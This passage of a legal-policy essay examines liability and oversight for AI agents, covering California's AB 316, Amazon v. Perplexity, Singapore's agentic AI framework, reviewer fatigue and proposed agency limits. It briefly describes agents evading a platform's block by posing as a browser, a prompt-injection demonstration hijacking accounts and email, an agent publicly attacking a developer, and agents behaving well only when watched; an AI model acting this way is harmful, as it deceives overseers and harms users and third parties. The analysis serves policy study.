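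The same clause then bars the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". According to the law firm Baker Botts, some AI developers have tried this argument. The Judiciary Committee's analysis, written before the bill passed, found no case in which the argument had succeeded, so the statute is largely preventive.

Clause (c) preserves other defences and evidence. The legislature added it on 2 September 2025, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, also titled *AB 316* (2025). TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that without the clause, courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved.

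To see what remains, suppose that the shop's agent wrongly reports a customer to a payment company for fraud, and the payment company freezes her account for a week. She sues the shop. The shop could still make arguments such as these:

- Causation: the payment company had already decided to freeze the account for another reason.
- Foreseeability: the shop tested the agent on thousands of complaints, and it never contacted a payment company.
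- Comparative fault: the payment company froze the account without checking the report, so it should bear part of the blame.

Even if the shop could use none of these arguments, it would not automatically lose, because the customer must first prove her claim. In a negligence case, she must prove that the shop owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her a loss. If she proves only that the shop's agent sent a false report, the shop can win without offering a defence. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, plaintiffs must still establish every element of their case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said that the bill would not make a case any easier to prove and that California should go further.

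AB 316 also preserves the defence of foreseeability, which limits the statute's effect. The shop may not argue that the agent acted autonomously, but it may argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. The two arguments will often rest on the same evidence, because an agent's autonomy is a large part of what makes it unpredictable. The statute therefore makes the most difference against a defendant that blames its software as if it were a separate party, as Air Canada did, and much less against a company that took sensible precautions and did not expect what its agent did.

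Clause (c) lets a defendant point to the fault of "any other person or entity". An AI agent without legal standing is presumably neither, so the shop cannot assign it a share of the blame. If a state made the agent a legal person, the shop might be able to assign it a share.

### Judging software that has no intentions

AB 316 does not change the many legal rules that depend on what somebody knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depends on intention, people might avoid it by giving the work to software. For example, a clerk who knowingly lies about a refund commits fraud, but an AI agent that makes the same false statement may not have the knowledge that fraud requires.

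Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done and do not inquire into anybody's state of mind. The standards apply to the conduct of humans, because Ayres and Balkin do not regard the programs themselves as responsible actors. A court would ask whether a reasonable business would have let its refund agent make such statements unchecked. In their view, replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care. In copyright, an AI company could rely on the fair use defence if it had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of infringement, which would avoid arguments over every output.

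In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) challenge the starting point. Drawing on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed strategies, they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an agent's conduct as intentional. The agent would not need legal personhood, because the law could attribute its conduct to someone else. Their approach might make a company liable when its agent carried out an elaborate fraud that no employee planned. For ordinary compensation, though, Ayres and Balkin's rule looks easier to use, since a judge does not have to decide what was going on inside a language model.

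Objective standards have a drawback too, because some intention requirements exist to protect defendants. American public officials who sue for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The rule protects newspapers that make honest mistakes when they criticise powerful people. If courts required only reasonable care when software drafted the words, a newspaper would have less protection for an article it wrote with AI than for one a reporter wrote alone.

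### Controlling the agent

Liability is supposed to make companies supervise their agents better, and Kolt asks how well they can do so. Kolt draws on agency law and the economics of delegation, without claiming that AI agents are agents in law. The article concentrates on a few difficulties familiar from human agents.

One problem is information asymmetry, where the agent has information the principal lacks. A user may be unable to tell in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised job, or afterwards whether it did the job properly. Another problem is discretion. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, but does not specify which customers it may target or what sales methods are acceptable. A third problem is loyalty. An AI agent may have no interests of its own and still fail to serve its user, for instance by passing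 confidential information to the company that built it.

Employers manage such problems with pay, supervision and penalties, and Kolt doubts that any of them will transfer easily:

1. A bonus does nothing for software that does not want money. Giving it that desire would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to prevent, as Oliver observes. Many failures also come from incompetence, which better incentives would not cure.
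2. Humans cannot follow agents that work at great speed and in great numbers. Other AI systems could monitor them, but these may fail in similar ways.
3. Fines and prison do not deter an agent that values neither money nor freedom, and shutting it down may be expensive if a business has come to depend on it.

Kolt therefore suggests that courts could divide liability among the humans involved, according to who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the laptop case, the shop could have shown customers the $200 limit, while the developer was better placed to fix a model that gives in to persistent customers. Some scholars think even well-designed human liability will not be enough, and would place agents inside companies of their own.

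Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, find this view too pessimistic because AI agents are software, which can be easier to monitor than people. Kolt partly agrees, since an agent can keep a detailed record of everything it does. Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and look to engineering for ways to avoid them. They oppose treating software as if it were a human agent, and suggest that doing so helps people who want to argue that AI is or will be conscious.

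Desai and Riedl rely heavily on application programming interfaces, or APIs, through which one program makes requests of another. The shop's payment system could reject every refund above $200, whatever the agent requests. Similarly, a pizza chain's ordering system could refuse the thousand-pizza order that Zittrain has worried an agent might place. Desai and Riedl also rely on value alignment, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes as the idea that an AI system must act according to its users' values. They think current alignment training neglects loyalty and conflicts of interest, and that agency law could supply what is missing. They also want agents to explain their actions so that users can reverse mistakes.

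These precautions are useful, but an interface blocks only what somebody thought to forbid. The payment system's limit would stop the shop's agent from paying $900, but the agent could still promise to pay it. MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh by publishing a blog post and leaving a comment, both of which it was allowed to do. Some agents also work by typing and clicking in an ordinary browser, as OpenAI's Operator did, so they do not need an interface designed for programs (whether a website must admit them is a question of computer-access law). Precautions also cost money, and a company has more reason to install them if it expects to pay for its agent's mistakes.

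### Giving the agent duties but no rights

The proposals so far place every legal duty on people and companies. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law also impose a broad set of duties on AI agents themselves, and require developers to design agents that obey them. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal only within the law. If the shop told it to refuse refunds that consumer law guarantees, the agent would not comply.

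The agent would not gain the right to own property or to sue. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical study of the proposal, calls this "legal actorship without legal personhood" because the agent has duties but no corresponding rights. O'Keefe and colleagues intend these duties to add to the liability of developers, deployers and users. They see the greatest need for them in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. A government staffed by what they call "AI henchmen" would also lose the safeguard of human officials who may refuse illegal orders.

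Older proposals of this kind called for programmers to translate a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, since language models can already read and reason about laws with some reliability. A future agent could look up the relevant statutes and cases, and consult a lawyer when the answer is unclear.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* objects that developers train AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so nobody can reduce what the models do to fixed rules. That makes it hard to guarantee that an agent will never break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues do not depend on fixed rules, but they do want "rigorous" compliance in high-stakes work, which training may not deliver. Existing law may also be the wrong standard. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions that are harmless when humans do them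 become harmful at the speed and scale of AI. One diner who books two restaurants and cancels one is a minor nuisance, but millions of agents doing the same could leave restaurants half empty every night.

It is also unclear what should happen when an agent breaches its duty, since fining it would be pointless. In practice the developer or operator would have to retrain it, withdraw it or compensate the victim. The duty could still help the victim in court, because she could point to a law the agent broke and might not need to prove what a careful developer would have done differently. The duty would also solve the technical problem with vicarious liability, because an agent with legal duties can commit a legal wrong, and a court could then make the company behind it pay.

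## Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission an agent needs

An AI agent that shops for someone has to use a retailer's website, and the retailer may not want it there. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI start-up whose Comet browser lets people send an agent into their Amazon accounts. Customers wanted to use the agent but Amazon objected, so the case raised the question of whose permission an agent needs.

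### What the agent did

Comet runs on the customer's own computer, as Google Chrome does, and has an optional agent called the Assistant. The judge who wrote the appeal court's opinion, Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes how it works. Suppose a customer asks for a coffee grinder:

1. Comet loads a page from Amazon, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
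3. The servers send back an instruction, such as to click on a particular grinder.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the cycle repeats.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, and the outcome of the appeal depended on this fact. If the customer has logged in, the agent works inside her account, where Amazon keeps her address, payment details and past orders.

Amazon's version of the history comes from its lawyer's letter to Perplexity, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). In 2024 Perplexity had placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts of its own, which could make returns difficult. It agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms. In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent in the store and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused and Amazon blocked the agent, but within 24 hours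 a new version of Comet got past the block. According to Smith, the companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the agent identified itself after the block.

Browsers identify themselves with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Comet's string named Google Chrome, so to Amazon the agent looked like a human shopper. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the site's public pages. Amazon argued in its complaint that trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity had already called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

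Amazon sued under two anti-hacking statutes. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. A victim can sue after losing at least $5,000 in a year. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act also covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes" a computer to be accessed. Both statutes carry criminal penalties.

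### From the customer's permission to the agent's

The obvious defence of the agent runs as follows:

1. The customer may use her Amazon account.
2. She may get someone or something else to use it for her.
3. She told the Assistant to use it.
4. So the Assistant may use the account.

The second step is the doubtful one. A gym member may use the gym and hire a personal trainer, but the gym can still refuse to let the trainer in. Similarly, the customer can give the Assistant actual authority to buy things for her, but that does not oblige Amazon to give it access.

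The main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2016. Power ran a site that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' agreement, it also caused promotional messages to be sent to their Facebook friends. Power could reasonably have thought at first that its users' consent was enough. But the court held it liable because it carried on after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. Kaba quotes the court's warning that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse once a platform has withdrawn permission.

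Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco thought the Perplexity case was close, but on 9 March 2026 she sided with Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant*). Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. Its staff had also spent many hours building tools to keep Comet out, and the cost of that work easily met the $5,000 threshold. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reads the ruling as extending the *Power Ventures* principle to AI agents.

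This was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can make before trial if the plaintiff seems likely to win. Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and from using any accounts for that purpose. She also ordered Perplexity to delete the customer data its agent had collected from password-protected pages. Perplexity had objected that it would lose its head start in AI shopping, but she noted that people could still use Comet on other sites.

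She delayed the order for a week, and Perplexity appealed the next day. The Ninth Circuit then put the order on hold until it could hear the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

### Who entered Amazon's computers?

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user could be seen as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Tung added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to a news report on Stockopedia. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at the checkout. Amazon replied that Safari does not decide what to click. Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant, so Amazon regarded the Assistant's actions as Perplexity's.

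On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which Smith reads as a person or an organisation. The Assistant is neither, "however advanced" it may be, so the court asked whether Perplexity had used it to enter Amazon's computers. Smith concludes that it had not, because the user entered them with the Assistant's help, even though Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions.

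Smith also relies on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were illegally accessing Amazon's computers, every customer who used the Assistant there might be guilty of helping it. The court thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to expose those customers to criminal liability.

The court therefore never decided whether the customer's permission was enough. On its view, the Assistant is less like a personal trainer than a fitness watch that receives its coaching from the manufacturer's servers. When a gym admits a member wearing the watch, the manufacturer does not enter the building. This is close to the Restatement's view of software. Perplexity's argument that its agent was "mere computer software" fared better than Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity, because someone other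 than Perplexity was using the software.

This is a fairly convincing reading of "access" in the federal statute, but it is less convincing for the California statute, which also covers causing access. The customer asked for a coffee grinder, but the instructions on what to click came from Perplexity's servers. Smith states that the user is the relevant person under that statute too, but does not explain why Perplexity's instructions don't count as a cause.

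The ruling also depends heavily on where the software runs. Many agents browse from their developer's servers, which contact the website directly. The developer of such an agent could be in a much weaker position, even if the agent bought the same coffee grinder for the same customer. Smith leaves open whether Perplexity itself could control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court.

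### The store's rules and the shopper's choice

Amazon has good reasons to want to know when software is spending its customers' money. The most serious is the risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or picture and a language model follows them as if they came from its user. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes a demonstration by Brave, a rival browser company. A user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and instructions planted in the page let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account and copy email from their Gmail. A dishonest seller might plant instructions in a product photo on Amazon to get agents to buy the product or write fake reviews. If Amazon could recognise agents, it could watch for this and perhaps ask customers to confirm unusual orders.

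Amazon also worries that customers will blame it for a bad purchase. Kaba complains that Comet may miss the best price and does not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way.

The evidence for these dangers was limited. Only one of the security problems Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. Perplexity said it had dealt with the risks. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* adds that ordinary browsers regularly turn out to have flaws at least as bad, and doubts that security alone explains the lawsuit.

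Perplexity's explanation was that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising and that nobody can talk them into buying more. Amazon's search results include products that sellers have paid to promote. A customer might reasonably prefer an assistant that skips the promoted products and sorts the rest by what she cares about, and she may doubt that Amazon's assistant would do that. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so a ban on Comet would also keep out a competitor.

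Educated Guesswork places the dispute in a longer quarrel between websites and browsers. Many browser developers think a browser should serve its user even when the site's owner would prefer otherwise, for example by blocking ads or translating a page. On this view, a shopper who installs Comet has chosen a different way to view the store and does not need Amazon's approval. But Comet can also place orders, and when an agent buys the wrong thing, Amazon has to handle the return. Amazon therefore has a stronger claim to set some rules for agents than for ad blockers.

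Amazon's most reasonable demand seems to be that the agent identify itself. This asks for much less than a ban, and passing off an agent as a human shopper looks dishonest. Part of this behaviour has an innocent explanation, though. Websites often give unfamiliar browsers a worse version of the page, so new browsers imitate popular ones. Even Chrome's user-agent string, the text it sends to identify itself to websites, contains the names of Mozilla and Safari.

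Perplexity also had a less innocent reason not to identify Comet, since an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Amazon's terms would have kept Comet out of customers' accounts even if it had identified itself. A duty to identify an agent is therefore hard to separate from the question of whether the platform must then let it in. A legislature could require agents to identify themselves and platforms to admit them, perhaps letting platforms refuse only for reasons such as security, but neither statute in this case does so.

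Amazon would learn from an accurate user-agent string that the visitor was an agent and which company had made it. The string would not name the person responsible, which an entry in an agent registry might do, but Amazon already knew whose account the agent was using. Shambaugh, by contrast, knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent but not whose it was.

### Who can still be sued

For now, a developer in Perplexity's position is probably not liable to the platform under the anti-hacking laws for visits that a user requested. The question remains open because the Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win. Smith adds that the opinion does not address whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including tort claims (lawsuits over wrongs such as negligence).

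*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), a guest post by the lawyer Kieran McCarthy on Eric Goldman's law blog, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity "might not be out of the woods". Goldman, who teaches internet law, adds a comparison with a 2007 case that Ticketmaster brought against a company called RMG. RMG apparently supplied ticket brokers with software for buying seats quickly, and helped them avoid Ticketmaster's blocks by relaying their requests through many internet addresses. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories, although the brokers operated the software. Amazon might still find a theory that works against Perplexity.

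Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* argues that the ruling shifts liability without removing it. If the user is the one who enters Amazon's computers, Amazon can pursue her. Smith notes that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service, so it could presumably close her account or sue her for breach of contract. According to Techdirt, fear of a public backlash may be all that stops Amazon from suing. Holding the user liable would be strange, because Perplexity decided how Comet identified itself and most customers have never heard of a user-agent string.

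OpenAI was running its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so there was no user to take the developer's place. Techdirt therefore doubts that the ruling will help OpenAI much. But a prosecutor or plaintiff would still have to show that the access was intentional, which is difficult if no human decided to break in.

The courts have not considered who should compensate people harmed by an agent. Suppose a seller hides instructions in a photo of a blender, and they cause a customer's Assistant to order ten blenders and post a false review of a rival product. The customer loses money and the rival loses sales. The dishonest seller should pay, if anyone can find him. Otherwise, the rival might sue the customer, who "accessed" the site in the Ninth Circuit's sense but was not careless, or Perplexity, which could have protected its agent better. Amazon might also share the blame for failing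 to check the photo.

Kaba says that Perplexity's terms disclaim responsibility for data security. Like OpenClaw's licence, these terms might limit a customer's claim but not the rival's. In California, AB 316 would stop Perplexity from blaming the Assistant's autonomy, but not from arguing that the attack was unforeseeable or that the seller, the customer or Amazon was at fault.

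## Singapore's framework: named humans and organisations stay responsible

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) advises companies on what to do before they put an agent to work. An American court, by contrast, would decide who should have protected the blender customer only after she had lost her money. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that oversees Singapore's digital industries, released the framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after hearing from more than 60 companies. Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 papers on the subject in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* and knew of no other formal framework written specifically for AI agents.

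Under IMDA's framework, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them stay accountable for what the agents do. Jasmin Lau, a minister, told Parliament in November 2026 that agents "can act for us, but they cannot answer for us" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

### The four parts

IMDA wrote the framework mainly for operators, whether they build their own agents or buy them. In the first part, it asks them to limit the risk in advance. A company should consider how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Mistakes are more likely if the agent plans its own steps or reads untrusted text from the web, and more harmful if it handles sensitive data or takes irreversible actions. The company should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. IMDA prefers limits that work even if the agent doesn't follow instructions, so a company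 that doesn't want its agent to delete files should remove the delete tool rather than instruct the agent not to use it.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests this way. Its agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it works out a solution and waits for an engineer to approve it. It does not handle the riskiest 10%, which include security changes.

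Each agent should also have its own identity, which the company ties to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The last option is a little odd, because a supervising agent is also software, so someone would have to follow the chain further to reach a person.

The second part, on making humans accountable, divides the work inside the company. Senior managers decide what the agent may do. Product teams build, test and monitor it. Security staff look for weaknesses, and the employees who use the agent follow the rules and report faults. If other companies supply the model or the tools, the contract should set out each company's obligations. IMDA therefore influences model developers mostly through their customers' contracts, and a small firm may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company.

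IMDA also recommends human approval before actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. Users can add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase price. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should block it.

The third part covers technical controls. Companies should test how an agent carries out a whole task as well as its final answer, then release it gradually. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without outside tools. Companies should also keep logs that nobody can delete. Such a log could have helped Shambaugh, because the operator of MJ Rathbun erased the agent's machine.

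The fourth part concerns end users, both employees and customers. Employees need training, including enough practice to do the work themselves if the agent fails. Organisations should tell customers at the point of contact that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do, how it uses their data and which human to contact if it goes wrong. IMDA also suggests asking customers to double-check what the agent tells them. That warning is sensible, but it is a weak defence for an organisation whose agent misinforms a customer, as Air Canada found in the *Moffatt* case.

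### Voluntary advice and ordinary liability

A company can ignore the framework without penalty. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' behaviour. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, a member of Parliament, asked what would cause the government to turn the framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), did not say what would, but promised to keep monitoring how companies use agents. By October the government was studying stronger safeguards, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). The EU's AI Act, by comparison, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

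The framework doesn't entitle victims to compensation, so they have to rely on ordinary law. IMDA asked a group of more than 20 Singapore lawyers how well that law would work, and they analysed a hypothetical case under negligence and strict liability. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann, the group agreed that AI agents are not legal persons and so cannot be agents in the legal sense. Singapore's product liability rules do not cover losses from AI. A victim who has no contract with the company will probably have to prove that somebody was careless.

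Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* reports that the group left open who bears the loss when everyone took proper precautions and the agent still did something nobody expected. The group suggested considering who benefits from the agent and how reasonable it was to rely on it. These considerations would often point to the operator, but they are not a rule.

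EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026) reported that on 6 November 2026 government agencies separately warned users of personal agents that they remain responsible for how they use them and may be liable for what the agents do. IMDA has also published guidance on OpenClaw, the software behind both Ash and MJ Rathbun, which advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods or giving one agent unrestricted access. It also recommends enforcing human approval through the system itself, because an agent may "forget" an instruction to ask. Such a control could have sent Ash's reset request to Chris instead of Natalie. The guidance would have helped Shambaugh less, because an anonymous hobbyist can easily ignore it.

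### A complaints agent in a public forum

Consider a broadband company in Singapore whose agent answers complaints on a public forum. The agent can read posts, look up accounts, publish replies and give customers credit on their bills. The company follows IMDA's advice and puts names to the main duties:

- Farah, the head of customer service, decides what the agent may do and makes sure that someone oversees it properly.
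- Daniel, a product manager, has it built, tested and monitored, and deals with the company that supplies the model.
- Mei, a supervisor, approves its riskier actions.

A notice on the forum tells customers that an AI agent writes the replies, and gives an address for reaching Farah's office. The company sets these limits:

| What the agent wants to do | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Read a complaint and look up the account | Nobody |
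| Post general advice, such as how to restart a router | Nobody, but Mei reads a sample each week |
| Give a credit of up to $20 | Nobody |
| Give a larger credit | Mei; the billing system blocks it until she agrees |
| Post anything about a customer's account, or blame someone in public | Mei |
| Delete a customer's post | Nobody can, because the agent has no tool for it |

IMDA leaves most of these choices to the company, and one of them is debatable. IMDA lists sending communications as an example of an irreversible action, and MDDI told Parliament that companies should not allow irreversible actions without human review. Taken literally, this would require Mei to approve every reply, so the agent would save the company little work. The company has decided that a bad tip about a router is easy to correct, but that readers may copy and remember a false statement about a person.

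For every reply, the log records the complaint, the account the agent opened, its draft, what Mei saw, her decision and how long she took. The agent's explanation of its reasoning is less useful because, as IMDA warns, a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

A customer called Arun complains that his connection has failed. The agent opens the account of another customer with the same name and drafts a reply saying that the company cut Arun off because he owes three months' bills. Mei approves the reply after 20 seconds, and one of Arun's clients reads it.

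Arun writes to the address on the forum. Daniel finds the mistake in the log and changes the system so that the agent must match an account number before it opens a record. Farah explains to Arun what happened, and the company corrects the post. IMDA does not specify which employee should give the explanation, but Farah is the natural choice because she decided how the company would use the agent. If Arun has lost the client, he can still sue the company for defamation, and the log would be valuable evidence.

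So the company can explain and correct the error, and pay if a court orders it to. But Mei approved the post, and her manager may want to know why.

### How well people review an agent's work

On a busy day Mei receives 300 drafts, which gives her 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift if she does nothing else. The draft about Arun had the right name, a plausible reason and a polite tone. She would have had to open the account and notice that the address belonged to someone else to catch the mistake.

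People who oversee agents often miss mistakes of this sort. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers observed 36 people overseeing a coding agent whose work contained defects that nothing on the screen drew attention to. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Mei may sincerely believe that she checked the draft about Arun, but her belief is little evidence that the check could have found the error.

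A clearer display may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. People who were shown the usual long list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers designed a screen that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. IMDA's advice to keep approval requests short would probably save Mei time, but it might not improve her decisions.

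*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives several explanations. Users who must keep approving requests stop paying close attention (approval fatigue). People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they are more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own (anchoring). The company could reduce anchoring by showing Mei the complaint and the account before the agent's draft.

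The evidence is limited because thirty-six people is a small group and checking code differs from checking replies to customers. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight either uses artificial laboratory tasks or contains no data. Companies nevertheless depend heavily on human judgement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, of which 74% relied mainly on humans to evaluate the results.

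IMDA knows about these problems and asks companies to audit their reviewers. It suggests recording how often reviewers overrule the agent, since a low rate may mean they approve everything. But the rate is hard to interpret. If Mei rejects three of her 300 drafts, she may have caught all of the agent's mistakes or only three of 15. The company could find out by planting mistakes and counting how many she catches, as airports do when they add images of weapons to baggage scans.

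### The moral crumple zone

The company may be tempted to blame Mei, because the log has her name beside the approval. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names people in Mei's position after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even if that human had little control over what happened.

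One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft until it stalled. Many accounts of the crash focused on their errors. But automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and the crew suddenly had to take over while the speed sensors were blocked.

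The human in the loop is sometimes at fault. If Mei had ten drafts a day and approved them all unread, she would deserve some of the blame. A fair test is whether a careful person with her time and information would have caught the mistake. With 300 drafts a day, even a careful supervisor would miss some, and the company decided how many to send her.

One reply to Elish's worry is to have fewer, better checkpoints. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. Every routine request uses up attention the reviewer needs for the dangerous ones, so the safest number of requests is lower than the maximum, although most people would call the second system safer. If the company sent Mei only the 40 riskiest drafts, she would have 12 minutes for each and could open every account.

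Tencent, the Chinese technology company, takes a similar approach with its coding agent, according to IMDA. The agent reads files without asking, but by default it asks for approval before changing them. It explains complicated commands in plain language, and the user must approve each suspicious command even if they have allowed similar ones before.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide in advance which drafts are risky, and nobody sees the others before they go out. How well the drafts are sorted greatly affects how much human review is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The second system was presumably better at showing which of its answers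 were doubtful.

Another reply is to hold the organisation responsible, because the company chose the agent, the number of supervisors and the screen Mei sees. Vicarious liability already largely does this for financial compensation. Arun would sue the company, and probably wouldn't learn Mei's name.

This doesn't protect Mei from her own employer. The framework holds both the organisation and the human overseers accountable but does not explain how to divide the blame between them. However, in one of its case studies, the accounting firm PwC Singapore uses agents to draft reports and makes the project owner accountable for ensuring proper human oversight. By that standard, Farah has to answer for Mei's workload.

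The audits that IMDA recommends could help Mei or be used against her. If the company recorded her response times, it knew for months that she was approving drafts in 20 seconds, and it should have hired more supervisors or sent her fewer drafts. But IMDA also suggests looking for "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ from everyone else's. A company could use the same figures to single out Mei without changing the system.

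### Limiting the agent itself

Companies could also build agents that need less watching. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring how much agency an agent has and setting legal limits on it. They treat agency as separate from intelligence, so that a very capable model could still have little of it. They divide it into three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity: how consistently the agent sticks to its own preferences and ways of deciding from one task to the next.
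- Independent operation: how far it goes ahead on reasonable assumptions without stopping to ask a human.
- Goal persistence: how long it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

The measurement would take place inside the model. A language model represents what it processes as long lists of numbers. Earlier researchers found patterns in those numbers that correspond to the model's estimate of a user's age or education, and they could change how the model responded to the user by strengthening or weakening such a pattern. Boddy and Joseph expect to find similar patterns for the three dimensions of agency.

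Each dimension would have a slider running from −1 to 1. If *h* is the model's list of numbers at some point in its processing and *v* is the pattern for persistence, the system would replace *h* with *h* + α*v*. A positive α makes the agent more persistent and a negative one less so. A second detector would measure the result, and the system would adjust α until the measurement matched the slider.

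Regulators could then require developers to test agents under attack and show that the agents stay within their limits. They could set lower limits for sensitive work and an absolute ceiling for agents that might endanger society as a whole. Boddy and Joseph compare this ceiling to emission standards for cars. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency.

Reading the model's internal state has an advantage over watching its behaviour, because it might expose an agent that behaves well only when watched. But Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that the sliders work, and they acknowledge that the method needs testing on different kinds of agent. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't usually have. Developers would therefore have to do much of the work, whereas Singapore's framework places most of the responsibility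 on operators.

Less agency also may not always mean less harm. A low setting for persistence might have stopped MJ Rathbun from pursuing a quarrel over rejected code. But Ash gave in to a stranger who kept pressing it, and an agent with less rigid preferences might have given in sooner. The damage an agent can do also depends on its tools, and no slider would have restricted the commands Ash could run.

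## Registries that tie each agent to a responsible party

IMDA asks a company to tie each of its agents to a named person or department, but outsiders cannot look up that link. Shambaugh needed a record he could consult himself, and several scholars have proposed registries of AI agents that would provide one. Some of these registries would only identify the person or company behind an agent, while others would also make the agent a legal entity with money to compensate victims.

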